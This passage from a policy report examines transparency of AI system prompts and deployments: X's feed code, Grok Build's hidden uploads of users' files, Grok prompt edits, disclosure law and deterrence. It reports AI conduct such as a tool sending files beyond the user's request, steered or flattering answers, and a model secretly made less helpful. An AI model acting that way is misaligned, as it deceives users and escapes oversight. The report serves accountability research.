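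The ranking step shows why these gaps matter. A model predicts how likely someone is to take actions such as liking, replying to or sharing a post. The software multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results. All 30 weights in the release are set to 0.0, so with the published values every post would start with a score of zero. X must load the real values from somewhere else. Readers can see that X can reward replies more than likes, but they can't see whether it does.

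Grok also labels posts in this system. Some labels mark spam or low quality, and one records whether a post leans politically left or right. According to a comment in the code, the political label is only for measurement, and Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release that uses it for ranking. The code can, however, log how many left-leaning and right-leaning posts each viewer received. This logging is turned off in the published version, but outsiders can't see whether it is also off on X's servers.

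The release also contains code that the feed no longer uses. In 2023, X multiplied the scores of authors with a paid checkmark by four for viewers who followed them and by two for others. By 2025 it had removed these boosts or left them in unused code, so a reader who found one might have reported a rule that X no longer applied. Paid status still goes into the ranking model, but the release does not show whether it helps or hurts a post. But old code is not always safe to ignore, because retired instructions returned to Grok's live prompt in July 2025.

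In 2023 Musk said that X would update its algorithm every 24 to 48 hours. By the time of the audit, the public repository had received only two substantive updates, in July 2023 and September 2025. Bekavac and Mayer therefore make claims only about the released code, not the code X runs. They also did not examine the rewritten system that X published in a separate repository in January 2026, which may have fewer gaps or different ones.

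They ask X for its live settings, Grok's prompts and test results, a list of the parts in use, and public versions that are updated whenever the live system changes. Even with Grok's prompts and weights, an auditor could not fully reproduce its labels, because the model may label the same post differently the next time. The auditor would also need the labels X had stored.

### Grok Build and the switch on the server

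Grok Build, xAI's programming tool, runs partly on the user's computer, which makes it much easier to check than X's feed. The discovery in July 2026 that it was uploading users' files did not depend on source code.

cereblab (2026), in *What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI*, sent the tool's internet traffic through a program that could decrypt and record it. The researcher put a file containing a unique phrase into a software project and told Grok to reply "OK" without opening any files. The tool uploaded the project anyway, along with its history. cereblab rebuilt the project from the recorded upload and found the phrase inside.

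In a test with a 12-gigabyte project, the tool had sent more than 5 gigabytes to xAI's storage by the time cereblab stopped recording. It had sent only 192 kilobytes to the model, so Grok could not have needed the rest to answer. Turning off the "Improve the model" setting did not stop the uploads. cereblab added that none of this proved xAI had trained on the files.

On July 13 the uploads stopped, although cereblab was still running the same version of the tool. xAI had changed a server setting that the tool checks. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the company discussed the problem on X but issued no security advisory or changelog entry. Users could not have detected the change by comparing the program on their computers before and after that date, because the files were identical.

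xAI published the source code two days later. According to Gergely, in *Grok’s CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud*, Musk promised to do so after OpenAI's Sam Altman criticized the uploads on X. OpenAI's own programming tool, Codex, was already open source. The release seems to have been rushed, as an engineer who tried to run its tests got more than 190 errors before they would start.

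Willison (2026) found that the release had 844,530 lines of code in a single commit. It included the tool's main system prompt, so readers could see xAI's instructions to the model. But without earlier commits, they could not see when xAI had added the upload feature, who had written it, or whether anyone had objected. Willison also found remains of the upload code, including one function that now only returned an error.

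The program that xAI distributed, however, still contained the upload code, according to an analysis of version 0.2.99 cited by The Hacker News. The analysis found that only the server setting kept the code from running, so xAI could have switched it on again without asking users to install anything. This may not contradict what Willison saw, because xAI could have disabled the function in later versions, but it shows that reading the source is not enough to know what an installed program can do.

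In *Grok Build Is Now Open Source* (2026), an individual developer tried to match the official Mac program to the public code. The build commit listed in version 0.2.102 was not in the public repository. The public code may simply have been out of date, since xAI copies it from a private repository from time to time. Tech Dev Notes' *Grok Build Src 8adf9013a092* (2026) records that the July 16 copy was version 0.2.101, one version behind. But outsiders could not confirm this explanation or find the commit behind version 0.2.93, which had uploaded the files.

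Users can still protect themselves in ways that readers of X's code cannot. They can compile Grok Build from the public source, run that copy instead of the official one, and watch what it sends. Once their files reach xAI's servers, they have to rely on the company's account of what happens there. Musk promised that xAI would delete all the uploaded data, but no outsider can verify that it has.

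### What would prove a match

For a program that people install, a reproducible build would mostly settle whether the published source matches the program they run. The company publishes the source and exact build instructions, and anyone who follows them gets a file identical to the official one. *Grok Build Is Now Open Source* lists a reproducible build among the things missing from xAI's release. The official program carries xAI's digital signature, but that proves only who distributed it. Even a reproducible build would not show what instructions the server will later send to the program.

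A chatbot's system prompt is harder to verify because users never receive the file. If a company loaded the live prompt directly from its public repository, every edit would leave a public commit, and the company would have a practical reason to keep the repository current. xAI's GitHub page shows that the company updated the public definitions for its API in August 2026, nine months after it last updated Grok's public prompts. Other companies' software can depend on the API definitions, while Grok apparently works just as well when its public prompts are out of date.

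Outsiders would still have to take the company's word that the product loads the public file. They could get some evidence by testing whether the chatbot immediately follows a new public commit. But a setting on the server could send some users a different file, and software could add instructions afterwards, as happened to Grok in July 2025. Only publishing the final prompt sent to the model, with users' private information removed, would reveal such additions.

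Signed hashes are useful when a company doesn't want to publish its prompt. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file. If Hollis Garden Supply changed the limit in Fern's prompt from 150 words to 160, the hash would be completely different. A digital signature on the hash shows that Hollis issued it. Hollis could publish a signed, dated hash for every edit and keep the prompt secret. If a court or regulator later demanded the prompt, it could calculate the hash of the text Hollis handed over and check that it matched the published one.

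Anthropic does not publish the wording of the reminders it inserts into conversations, but it could publish a hash of each one. It would have to add secret random characters to each reminder before calculating the hash, because otherwise people could guess the wording and use the hash to check their guesses. Readers would then know when a reminder changed, but not what had changed.

Replicate, one of the hosts in the scorecard, identifies each version of a model by a hash and keeps old versions available. Abraham and Bucknall call this the strongest link they found between a tested model and a deployed one, and argue that no technical barrier prevents such links elsewhere. But a hash proves only that two files are identical. Customers still have to trust Replicate to run the version whose hash it reports. Similarly, a company could sign the hash of one prompt while its chatbot used another,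 though the signature would at least make the false statement easy to prove if the real prompt leaked or came out in court.

Cryptographic proofs could reduce the need for that trust. A host supplies mathematical evidence that a reply came from a particular model, and anyone can check it without seeing the weights. The main obstacle has been the amount of computation involved. zkLLM, one system that Chauvin and colleagues describe, took several minutes to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion weights, far too slow for a chatbot. A newer method called TOPLOC needs much less computation, but like the others it requires the host's cooperation. A proof also covers only the calculation it includes, so if it left out the system prompt, an employee could add a line to the prompt without invalidating any proof.

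## Rules that require disclosure of prompts or changes

Anthropic and xAI chose to publish their system prompts. As of December 2026, the main US and EU rules on advanced AI do not require a company to publish its chatbot's system prompt. US agencies that buy AI may ask to see the prompt, and companies that follow the EU's code of practice have to give it to a regulator. California and New York require developers to report serious incidents, but define those incidents so narrowly that none of the edits to Grok would have counted.

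### US federal purchasing

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order President Trump signed on July 23, 2025, applies to language models that federal agencies buy. Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. Vendors can meet the requirement to be transparent about such judgments by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other documents, so they don't have to disclose the prompt.

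*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo from the White House Office of Management and Budget, requires agencies to request four things from every vendor: an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training and test results, guides for users, and a way to send feedback. An agency that needs more assurance for its planned use may request other items, including system prompts and the types of output that the vendor's filters restrict. If the vendor did not develop the model, the agency can ask which classifiers, prompts or extra training the vendor has added. This would help an agency that buys through a reseller and cannot otherwise see which part of the prompt each company wrote.

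The vendor gives these documents to the agency, and the memo does not require anyone to publish them. The memo addresses updates only in a footnote, which advises agencies to "consider requiring" new disclosures when a vendor adds features or components. That would cover a new search tool but probably not a changed sentence in an existing prompt. An agency could read a vendor's prompt before signing a contract in January and never learn of an edit in February, unless the contract included a stricter term.

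The memo advises agencies to make the disclosure requirements a condition of payment, so a vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose the contract. Hickok (2026) criticized the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The first criticism also applies to prompts, because agencies don't have to check that the prompt a vendor provides is the one in use.

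The memo remains in force until December 11, 2027, unless the budget office decides otherwise. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies, and the U.S. Department of Energy (2026) issued mandatory procedures in May.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many agencies use, has proposed a stricter clause. Its first draft would have required contractors to notify the government of certain changes to their AI systems, according to JD Supra's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts*. A revised draft in June 2026 listed system prompts as one way a contractor might introduce bias. The revised draft would also let the government run unannounced tests without revealing its benchmarks in advance, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. Such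 tests could catch edits that a vendor had not reported. However, Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) notes that the draft exempts trade secrets from its documentation requirements, and a vendor might claim that its prompt is a trade secret. The clause was still a proposal in August 2026, when contractors submitted the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026).

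The February 2025 edit that told Grok to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump looks like the kind of hidden judgment the order prohibits. But the order would apply only if an agency had bought the edited product, so it doesn't protect people who use Grok on X.

### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act has extra rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, whose failures could have serious effects across the EU. Companies can sign a voluntary code of practice to show how they comply. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the safety and security commitments. xAI signed the safety and security chapter in 2025, while Meta declined to sign any of the code but still has to comply with the Act. Chan (2026) points out in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*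 that the European Commission expects companies outside the code to explain how their own measures meet the law.

Before releasing a model, a signatory gives the Commission's AI Office a Model Report. The report must explain how the company intends the model to behave, including which instructions take priority and which topics the model should refuse. It must also include the system prompt.

The code defines a system prompt as text given to a model "before a user interaction begins". Read literally, this definition excludes text that a company inserts later, such as the reminders Anthropic adds during a conversation. It might also exclude the February 2025 instruction to Grok, which was in the part of the prompt that handled search results.

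The code also refers to "the system prompt" as if each model had only one. Chan, a researcher at the policy institute GovAI, argues that companies must submit the prompts for all their own products that use the model, but not the prompts their customers write. He notes that Grok 4's chat prompt included an instruction about nonpartisan answers but its API prompt did not, so a regulator who saw only one could misjudge the risk of political manipulation. His reading fits the report's purpose but is not an official interpretation.

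After release, a signatory must update the report if it has reason to believe that its case for the model's safety has been "materially undermined". The code's examples of possible causes include further training, access to new tools, and more computing power for each answer. A company that makes such a change deliberately must finish updating the report before it releases the change. It must also send an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model's abilities and tendencies have not changed. Each update includes a changelog that explains what changed and why. Anthropic's public archive does not give reasons, so the AI Office should get a better record of why changes were made than the public does.

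Most prompt edits, such as telling a chatbot to write shorter answers, would not require an update, though deleting a rule against helping with biological weapons probably would. The instruction that made Grok bring up South Africa in May 2025 would be hard to classify as a systemic risk. xAI appears to have removed it within a day, so a report every six months could easily have missed it. Abraham and Bucknall's proposed disclosure trigger for changed components would cover all of these edits.

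Chan argues that submitted prompts must match those in use. He cites Grok's antisemitic posts as an example of what an unauthorized change can do, though xAI did not call the update behind them unauthorized. The code clearly supports his reading for the day a company submits its report, but less clearly for the months between updates. He suggests that the AI Office ask companies whether their prompts are current and compare them with leaked copies. It could also request documents on how a company prevents unauthorized changes, which could show what checks xAI added after the May 2025 edit.

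Signatories must also report serious incidents to the AI Office. The deadline depends on the harm, and runs from when the company learns that its model was involved:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a violation of EU laws that protect fundamental rights

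A final report is due within 60 days of resolving the incident. It must analyze the root cause, including the model's inputs and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. xAI's public statement on the May 2025 edit contained less than this. However, the off-topic remarks about South Africa probably would not have met any of the four thresholds, and the antisemitic posts are a borderline case. Grok's sexualized images from 2026 more plausibly fit the last category, because they could harm the mental health of the people in them and violate their privacy. The code lists non-consensual intimate images among the examples of risks that companies should consider.

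The AI Office has had the power to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. The Commission can inspect models, restrict access to them, and fine companies up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 and has opened a channel for whistleblowers (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). An employee who saw a colleague bypass prompt review could try that channel. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, including how many had occurred and what the companies had changed in response (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

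### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. New York's governor signed the act's final amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes how the amendment brought the law closer to California's. Both states put most of their requirements on "large frontier developers", which train the most computationally demanding models and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

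As introduced, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires a company to publish a transparency report when it releases a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report must cover basic facts such as languages, intended uses and restrictions, but it need not include the system prompt. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk.

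Each large developer must also publish a safety framework that explains how it decides whether a modification is substantial enough to report, so companies have a lot of freedom to set their own threshold. OpenAI's April 2025 update, which made its model flatter users, involved retraining, so it would have been more likely to count than a prompt edit. Even if it had counted, the report would not have had to mention flattery.

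Developers must separately report any "critical safety incident". The New York bill lists four kinds, and California's definition is essentially the same:

- unauthorized access to, or changes to or theft of, a model's weights, if this causes death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from causes such as weapons or cyberattacks
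- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

None of the Grok edits fits any of these categories. Nobody altered the weights, and the chatbot's remarks did not cause a catastrophe. The definition would probably miss much more dangerous edits too. Suppose an employee secretly changed a prompt so that a chatbot recommended ten times the safe dose of a medicine, and one person died. The first category covers weights, not prompts, and the second is meant for far larger disasters. A prosecutor could argue that the company had lost control of its model, but the company could answer that the model did what the employee told it to.

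When an incident qualifies, California gives the developer 15 days from discovery to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services, under the section of the law reproduced by Counsel Stack. New York allows 72 hours, and reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. In both states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* puts California's maximum penalty at $1 million per violation. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

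Illinois enacted a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026, which takes effect at the start of 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. Audits could detect unreviewed edits better than incident reports if they examine how a company approves changes to its live products.

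### What officials receive and what the public sees

Much of what companies must disclose under these rules is confidential.

| Rule | What officials receive | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| US purchasing memo | The system prompt, if an agency requests it | No disclosure required |
| EU code of practice | The system prompt, the full Model Report and incident reports | A summary of risks and safeguards, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
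| California SB 53 | Incident reports and assessments of risk from internal use | Safety frameworks, transparency reports and an anonymized annual summary of incidents |
| New York RAISE Act | Incident reports and assessments of risk from internal use | The same kinds of documents as in California |

California exempts its incident reports from public records requests, and New York's bill does the same. Under Section 22757.13 of California's Business and Professions Code, the first annual summary of incidents is due on January 1, 2027. New York's first is due a year later. Because the summaries combine and anonymize the incidents, readers may not be able to tell which companies had them.

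The Future of Life Institute quotes the EU code's requirement at the top of its comparison of eight AI developers. Of the eight, only xAI and Anthropic published prompts in November 2025. The other six were not necessarily violating the code, because a signatory can comply by sending its prompt to the AI Office without publishing it.

Confidential disclosure has advantages over publication. A company has less reason to withhold the wording of a classifier's rules from a regulator than from the public, and a regulator can demand internal records that show what a chatbot actually received. But officials have to know that something is wrong before they can ask about it. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three nonprofits and several researchers and politicians complained that the EU's most demanding rules rest on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to check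 those declarations.

The public cannot demand those records, but many more people can look for problems than a regulator can assign. Users were the first to notice Grok's remarks about South Africa, and Jess Asato's lawyers could quote xAI's published instructions. A company could use one archive for both regulators and the public, since the EU code lets signatories provide their specification through links.

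### When a published record misleads people

No rule covered here requires a public prompt archive, but a company that keeps one may be liable if it is misleading. US law prohibits deceptive business practices. Under the Federal Trade Commission's long-standing test, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead people acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The company need not have intended to deceive anyone. The next paragraphs apply this test to prompts and changelogs, which is this report's analysis and not a regulator's stated view.

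xAI's GitHub page described its files as the prompts for Grok long after the company had stopped updating them. A reader could reasonably have thought they were current. Materiality would be harder to prove, because few people choose a chatbot on the basis of its prompt repository. It would be easier with OpenAI's accidental cut to GPT-5.2's Extended thinking time, because people had chosen that setting to get longer thinking. The case would depend on what OpenAI had told them the setting would do, and on whether its later disclosure was enough.

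Grok's public instructions prohibited child sexual abuse material, and Oregon and Virginia now allege that xAI misled consumers about its safeguards. A state could argue that the published rule gave people false assurance. xAI could reply that a prompt instructs a model but does not promise that the model will follow it. That defense would be much weaker if the prompt Grok was actually running on had never contained the rule.

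The state laws on frontier AI have their own narrow ban on misleading statements. Under the New York bill, a developer may not make a materially false statement about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk, and a large developer may not misrepresent its compliance with its own framework. The bill exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith. xAI's framework lists instructing its models to refuse seriously harmful requests as a basic safeguard. If xAI knowingly removed those instructions from Grok while claiming to follow the framework, it could be breaking the law even though the edit itself was not a reportable incident. The ban would not cover a hidden political instruction.

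Consumer law can also discourage openness, because a company that publishes no prompt has made no statement about it that could be false. Companies that do publish can reduce their risk with little effort by labeling what they publish, as Anthropic now does on its index page. xAI could mark its old files as an archive and give the date it stopped updating them.

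## Whether publication deters unreviewed edits

The law does not require companies to publish their prompts, but doing so may deter unreviewed edits. An employee may hesitate to add a line to a live prompt without review if strangers can read it within minutes. A company that expects to have to explain its edits also has a reason to make a second person check them first. xAI may have hoped for this effect when it opened its prompt repository in May 2025 as a remedy for an unauthorized edit.

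Deterrence is easy to confuse with prevention and detection. Suppose again that an employee of Hollis Garden Supply wants Fern to recommend the shop's own fertilizer. If the shop's software blocks a new prompt until a second person approves it, it prevents the employee from making the edit alone, even if nobody outside the shop can read the prompt. If the employee makes the edit and a customer finds the new line an hour later, publication has helped detect the edit. Publication deters the employee only if they could make the edit but decide not to because customers would see it.

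### What deterrence depends on

For publication to deter an unreviewed edit, several things have to be true at once:

- The published prompt is the one the product is using.
- The company publishes each edit before it goes live or at the same moment.
- Somebody outside the company reads it.
- The company, at least, can identify the editor.
- Exposure costs the editor or the company something.

Publication can deter unreviewed edits even if the public never learns who made them. Neither Anthropic's archive nor xAI's repository lists the author of a change to the live prompt, but an employer with good internal logs can identify that person and impose consequences. Without such logs, exposure would embarrass the company, but the person who made the edit would have little to fear.

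Publication would not deter everyone from making unreviewed edits. According to xAI's head of engineering, the employee who told Grok to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump in February 2025 thought the change would help. Someone who believes that has no reason to hide the edit, so publishing it would do little to deter them. A reviewer who disagreed could still have stopped it. An employee who makes an edit as a protest or a joke may want as many people as possible to read it.

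### The cases so far

The incidents of 2025 and 2026 are a weak test of deterrence, but they show that the conditions for it rarely existed. The table uses Abraham and Bucknall's three layers. "Public" means the company's own published record described the change when it took effect.

| Change | Layer | Public? | Who noticed first | How long it ran | Record that followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
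| Grok told to ignore critics of Musk and Trump, February 2025 | System (prompt) | No, but Grok would recite it | Users | Unknown | Posts by an executive |
| ChatGPT's flattery, April 2025 | Model (weights) | Partly, in a vague release note | Some testers had doubts, then users complained | About five days | Two postmortems |
| Grok's remarks on South Africa, May 2025 | System (prompt) | No | Users | Hours; xAI gave no end time | Statement without the text of the edit |
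| Grok's "politically incorrect" line, July 2025 | System (prompt) | Yes | Reporters, within a day | Two days, then back in stricter form | Public commits |
| Old instructions returned to Grok, July 2025 | System (code that adds to the prompt) | No | Unclear | 16 hours | Apology listing the instructions |
| Claude's server faults, August 2025 | System (routing and server software) | No | Users | Up to six weeks | Postmortem |
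| ChatGPT's rerouting, September 2025 | System (routing) | Partly, in a narrower announcement | Users | Continued after its discovery | Executive's post, then a release note |
| Grok's sexualized images, from December 2025 | Unclear | Some of the instructions | Users | More than a month | No new commit |
| Word limit in Claude Code, April 2026 | System (prompt) | No | Unclear | Four days | Postmortem quoting the line |
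| Hidden limits in Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Model or system | Yes, in a 319-page document | Readers of the document | About a day | Apology and a changelog entry |

Only two of the ten changes were fully public from the start, and publicity deterred neither. xAI added the "politically incorrect" line to a repository it had opened less than two months earlier, and restored a version of it within days of the scandal over Grok's antisemitic posts. Anthropic described its plan to make Fable 5 secretly less helpful with some AI research in the model's system card, in a passage that Fortune (2026) called "buried". After the backlash, Anthropic told *Wired*, in a statement that Willison quoted, "we apologize for not getting the balance right". Exposure hurt Anthropic and led to a quick correction, but the prospect of it had not stopped the company from publishing the plan itself. Anthropic may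 have expected few people to read that far, or expected readers to agree.

Both of those changes were company policy. The edits that xAI called unauthorized happened before the repository existed, so they aren't evidence of whether a repository deters people. The other cases involved weights, servers, routing or prompts that the company had not published. The table therefore has no example of an employee making an unreviewed edit to a live prompt that the company was publishing at the time. It also couldn't include an employee who considered making such an edit and decided against it.

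The February 2025 edit to Grok's prompt comes closest to a test of deterrence. xAI deliberately let Grok reveal its instructions, so outsiders could read the live text as soon as it changed. An employee made the edit anyway. Users read the changed prompt, and xAI evidently knew who had edited it. But this is only one failure of deterrence, and the employee, who xAI said was still adjusting to its culture, may not have known that users could see the prompt. If so, the prompt's openness could not have deterred the employee.

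There is better evidence that publication helps with detection. Users noticed most of these changes first, while companies were often slow to see problems in their own products. Anthropic wrote that during the Claude Code complaints of spring 2026, neither its own use of the product nor its tests initially reproduced the problems users reported. A public prompt would at least have let those users check for a recent edit.

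Anthropic responded with a broad set of tests for every change to Claude Code's prompt. This preventive step did not involve publishing the prompt, so a company can tighten its controls in private. The tests could catch another line that makes Claude worse at programming, but they would probably miss an instruction to favor one politician, because coding tests are unlikely to mention politicians. A second person's approval is a better safeguard against that kind of edit.

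### A 16-hour edit under two ways of publishing

In July 2025, code separate from the prompt file added old instructions to Grok's prompt, and they stayed live for 16 hours. Suppose instead that an employee edits the prompt file itself at 11 PM on a Monday and someone at the company removes the new line at 3 PM on Tuesday.

In the first version of this example, staff copy the live prompt to a public repository by hand, one day after a change. They upload it at 11 PM on Tuesday, eight hours after the line was removed, so outsiders could not read the line while it was affecting answers. Outsiders may never read it, because someone has already restored the prompt that staff would be copying. An employee who knew the routine could make an edit after one upload and undo it before the next, leaving no public trace.

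In the second version, the product loads its prompt directly from the public repository. The employee has to make a public commit to change the prompt, so outsiders can read the line for all 16 hours. Removing it takes another commit, and both stay in the history unless the company rewrites it. Even then, anyone who had downloaded a copy earlier would still have the original.

The more often outsiders check a published prompt, the sooner an unreviewed edit is likely to end. Suppose an edit would otherwise last 16 hours, an outsider needs an hour to understand and report it, and the company needs two hours to respond. If a program checks the repository every hour, the edit lasts at most four hours. A daily check, like the one Willison runs on Anthropic's archive, helps less. It shortens the edit only if the check runs in the first 13 hours, a 13 in 24 (54 percent) chance. Averaged over all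 the times the daily check might run, the edit lasts about 12.5 hours.

| | Copied by hand a day later | Loaded from the repository, daily check | Loaded from the repository, hourly check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours the line could run with outsiders able to read it | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| How long the edit lasts | 16 hours | About 12.5 hours on average | 4 hours at most |
| Line stays in the public history | Probably not | Yes | Yes |

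The shorter times improve detection, but the permanent history matters more for deterrence because the employee can no longer count on removing the evidence. Direct loading also makes prevention easier. GitHub lets a repository's owner block changes to the main copy until a second person approves them, although administrators can often bypass the rule. A company that used this setting would enforce review and show the public the result through the same system.

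### Why nobody has measured the effect

xAI has admitted to two unauthorized edits, both in the three months before it opened the repository. It admitted to none in the following six months, during which it kept the repository more or less up to date. This looks like a success for publication, but the numbers are too small to support that conclusion.

If unauthorized edits happen at random and at a steady rate, the estimated chance of seeing none in the next six months depends heavily on when one starts counting, because there were so few incidents. Counting from the release of Grok 3 in mid-February 2025, there were two edits in three months, so one would expect about four in the next six, and the chance of seeing none would be only about 2 percent. Counting from Grok's launch in November 2023, there were two in 18 months, so one would expect about two-thirds of an edit in the next six,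 and the chance of seeing none would be about 51 percent. The shorter period exaggerates the rate because it begins just days before the first edit, while the longer one may understate it because xAI could have chosen not to disclose earlier edits.

xAI also promised new checks on employees and a monitoring team at the same time as the repository. If unauthorized edits really did become rarer, any of these measures could be the reason. Other companies don't provide a useful comparison either. Anthropic publishes prompts for its chat apps and OpenAI does not publish ChatGPT's, but none of the Claude or ChatGPT incidents in the table involved an unreviewed edit. The two companies also differ in too many other ways for anyone to attribute a difference to publication.

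The companies could collect better evidence. A company whose software rejects unapproved prompt changes could count the rejections before and after it starts publishing. A company with several products could publish the prompts for some of them first and compare attempted unreviewed edits across products. Even an annual count of prompt edits that bypassed review, with an account of how the company discovered them, would be more informative than the handful of cases that became scandals.

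### What disclosure has done in other fields

Researchers have studied the effects of disclosure longer in other industries, which have more firms to compare. Their results are mixed, and the differences are useful for thinking about AI disclosure.

In 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display letter grades for hygiene. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that inspection scores improved and that hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by about 20 percent. The study became a standard example of successful disclosure, but Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found that the illness result did not hold up with better data. A large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the grades began, so illness was likely to fall afterwards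 anyway, and it fell just as much in neighboring counties that had not changed their grading. Crediting xAI's repository with the lack of later unauthorized edits could be a similar mistake, and there is no comparison group to check against.

The evidence from drinking water is stronger. From the late 1990s, US water suppliers had to report violations to their customers every year, and larger suppliers had to mail the report to each customer. Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, studied 517 suppliers in Massachusetts and found that the mailing requirement reduced violations at the larger ones by 30 to 44 percent. The mailed reports went to people who could complain, whereas an AI company that posts a file on GitHub relies on people to look for it.

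Restaurant grades and water violations are also easy for customers to understand. A grade is one letter, and a violation is a breach of a known standard. But someone who reads a changed sentence in a 3,000-word prompt has to work out whether the change is good, bad or irrelevant, so a company probably has less to fear from publishing a prompt edit than a restaurant has from displaying a C.

### What users want to know about prompts

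In *Who Controls the Conversation?*, Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) tested whether ordinary users would be interested in system prompts. They collected 1,309 prompts, most of them from customized versions of ChatGPT that users had made for a single purpose, and sorted the contents into seven topics, such as the AI's role, its communication style and its safety rules. They then showed examples to 109 English-speaking AI users and asked for their opinions.

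Only 12 percent of the participants had been completely unaware that system prompts exist. When asked whether they wanted transparency about them, 68 percent said yes and 21 percent said it depended on the situation, often mentioning medical, legal or financial advice. Security risks were a valid argument against publication for 73 percent, so many participants wanted transparency despite seeing drawbacks. One participant worried that a prompt "could reflect the company's agenda". When participants divided 100 points among ten possible risks, they also gave the most to biased viewpoints.

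About 55 percent of survey respondents who answered a question about timing wanted information when the system changed. That is encouraging for deterrence, which depends on readers paying attention to edits, but people who say they want information may not read it. The sample was also small, and 44 percent of participants used AI at least once a day. On format, 27 percent preferred the complete prompt and 23 percent preferred a summary.

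A few careful readers may be enough to deter unreviewed edits if they can alert everyone else, as reporters and bloggers did with Grok. Summaries would help those warnings spread. Neumann and colleagues suggest giving users a brief "Prompt Quick Guide" to a prompt's main priorities, with full details in the product's settings. But a company can leave awkward parts out of its own summary, so the full text still has to be available for others to check.

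The researchers also call for companies to record what changed in a prompt, when, why and by whom, along with the expected effects, a plan for undoing the change, and the names of those who approved it. Anthropic's archive currently covers what changed and when. xAI's repository did the same while the company was updating it, with an occasional comment giving a reason. The missing parts matter most for deterrence, because an editor who has to give a reason and name an approver before a change goes live can't easily claim later that it was an accident. The researchers don't insist that the full record be public, so a company could publish the reason and the responsible team and give individual names only to auditors.

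Such a record might have prevented a mistake in their own paper. In the introduction, they write that xAI blamed "unauthorized changes" to the prompt for Grok's racist posts of July 2025, but xAI was describing the May edit. The two incidents are easy to confuse when the only accounts of them are statements on social media.

### Whether publication moves instructions out of sight

Critics can argue that publication changes where companies put instructions more than it changes their content. Grok's developer, for example, could keep a rule against discussing a subject out of the published prompt and enforce it through a classifier, a reminder inserted later or extra training. The product would behave much the same, and readers of the prompt would be worse informed than before because they would think they had seen the rules.

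Something like this happened in medicine after New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery in the early 1990s. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) found that hospitals and surgeons responded partly by avoiding the sickest patients, who would have worsened their figures. Those patients had worse outcomes as a result, even though the published figures were accurate for the cases they covered.

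Information can also disappear between editions of government AI records. Since 2023, the US government has published consolidated lists of the AI systems that federal agencies use or plan to use. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) compared the lists for 2023, 2024 and 2025, which grew from 710 entries to 3,611. Because the entries had no permanent identification numbers, the researchers matched them by title and description and checked doubtful pairs by hand.

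Agencies had to answer the most detailed questions about systems in the highest-impact category. Of 272 matched systems that agencies had classified in 2024 as affecting people's rights or safety, 44 were no longer in that category in 2025, so agencies no longer had to report on matters such as monitoring and appeals for them. Sixteen of the 44 moved to a middle category that required a written justification. The other 28 moved to the lowest category, which required none, and for 18 of them the agency gave no reason. Even the required justifications were often generic. The Department of Justice used the same sentence for all 32 of its entries in the middle category.

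Some inventory answers changed with no sign that the system itself had changed. In 2024, the Department of Homeland Security listed false positives and bias as risks of its Hurricane Score, which it used when reviewing individual cases. In 2025 it listed only false positives. In 2024 it also described a process for contesting the outcome, but a year later it wrote that the law ruled out an appeal. The department did not explain either change in the inventory, and someone who read only the 2025 entry would not know that the answers had changed.

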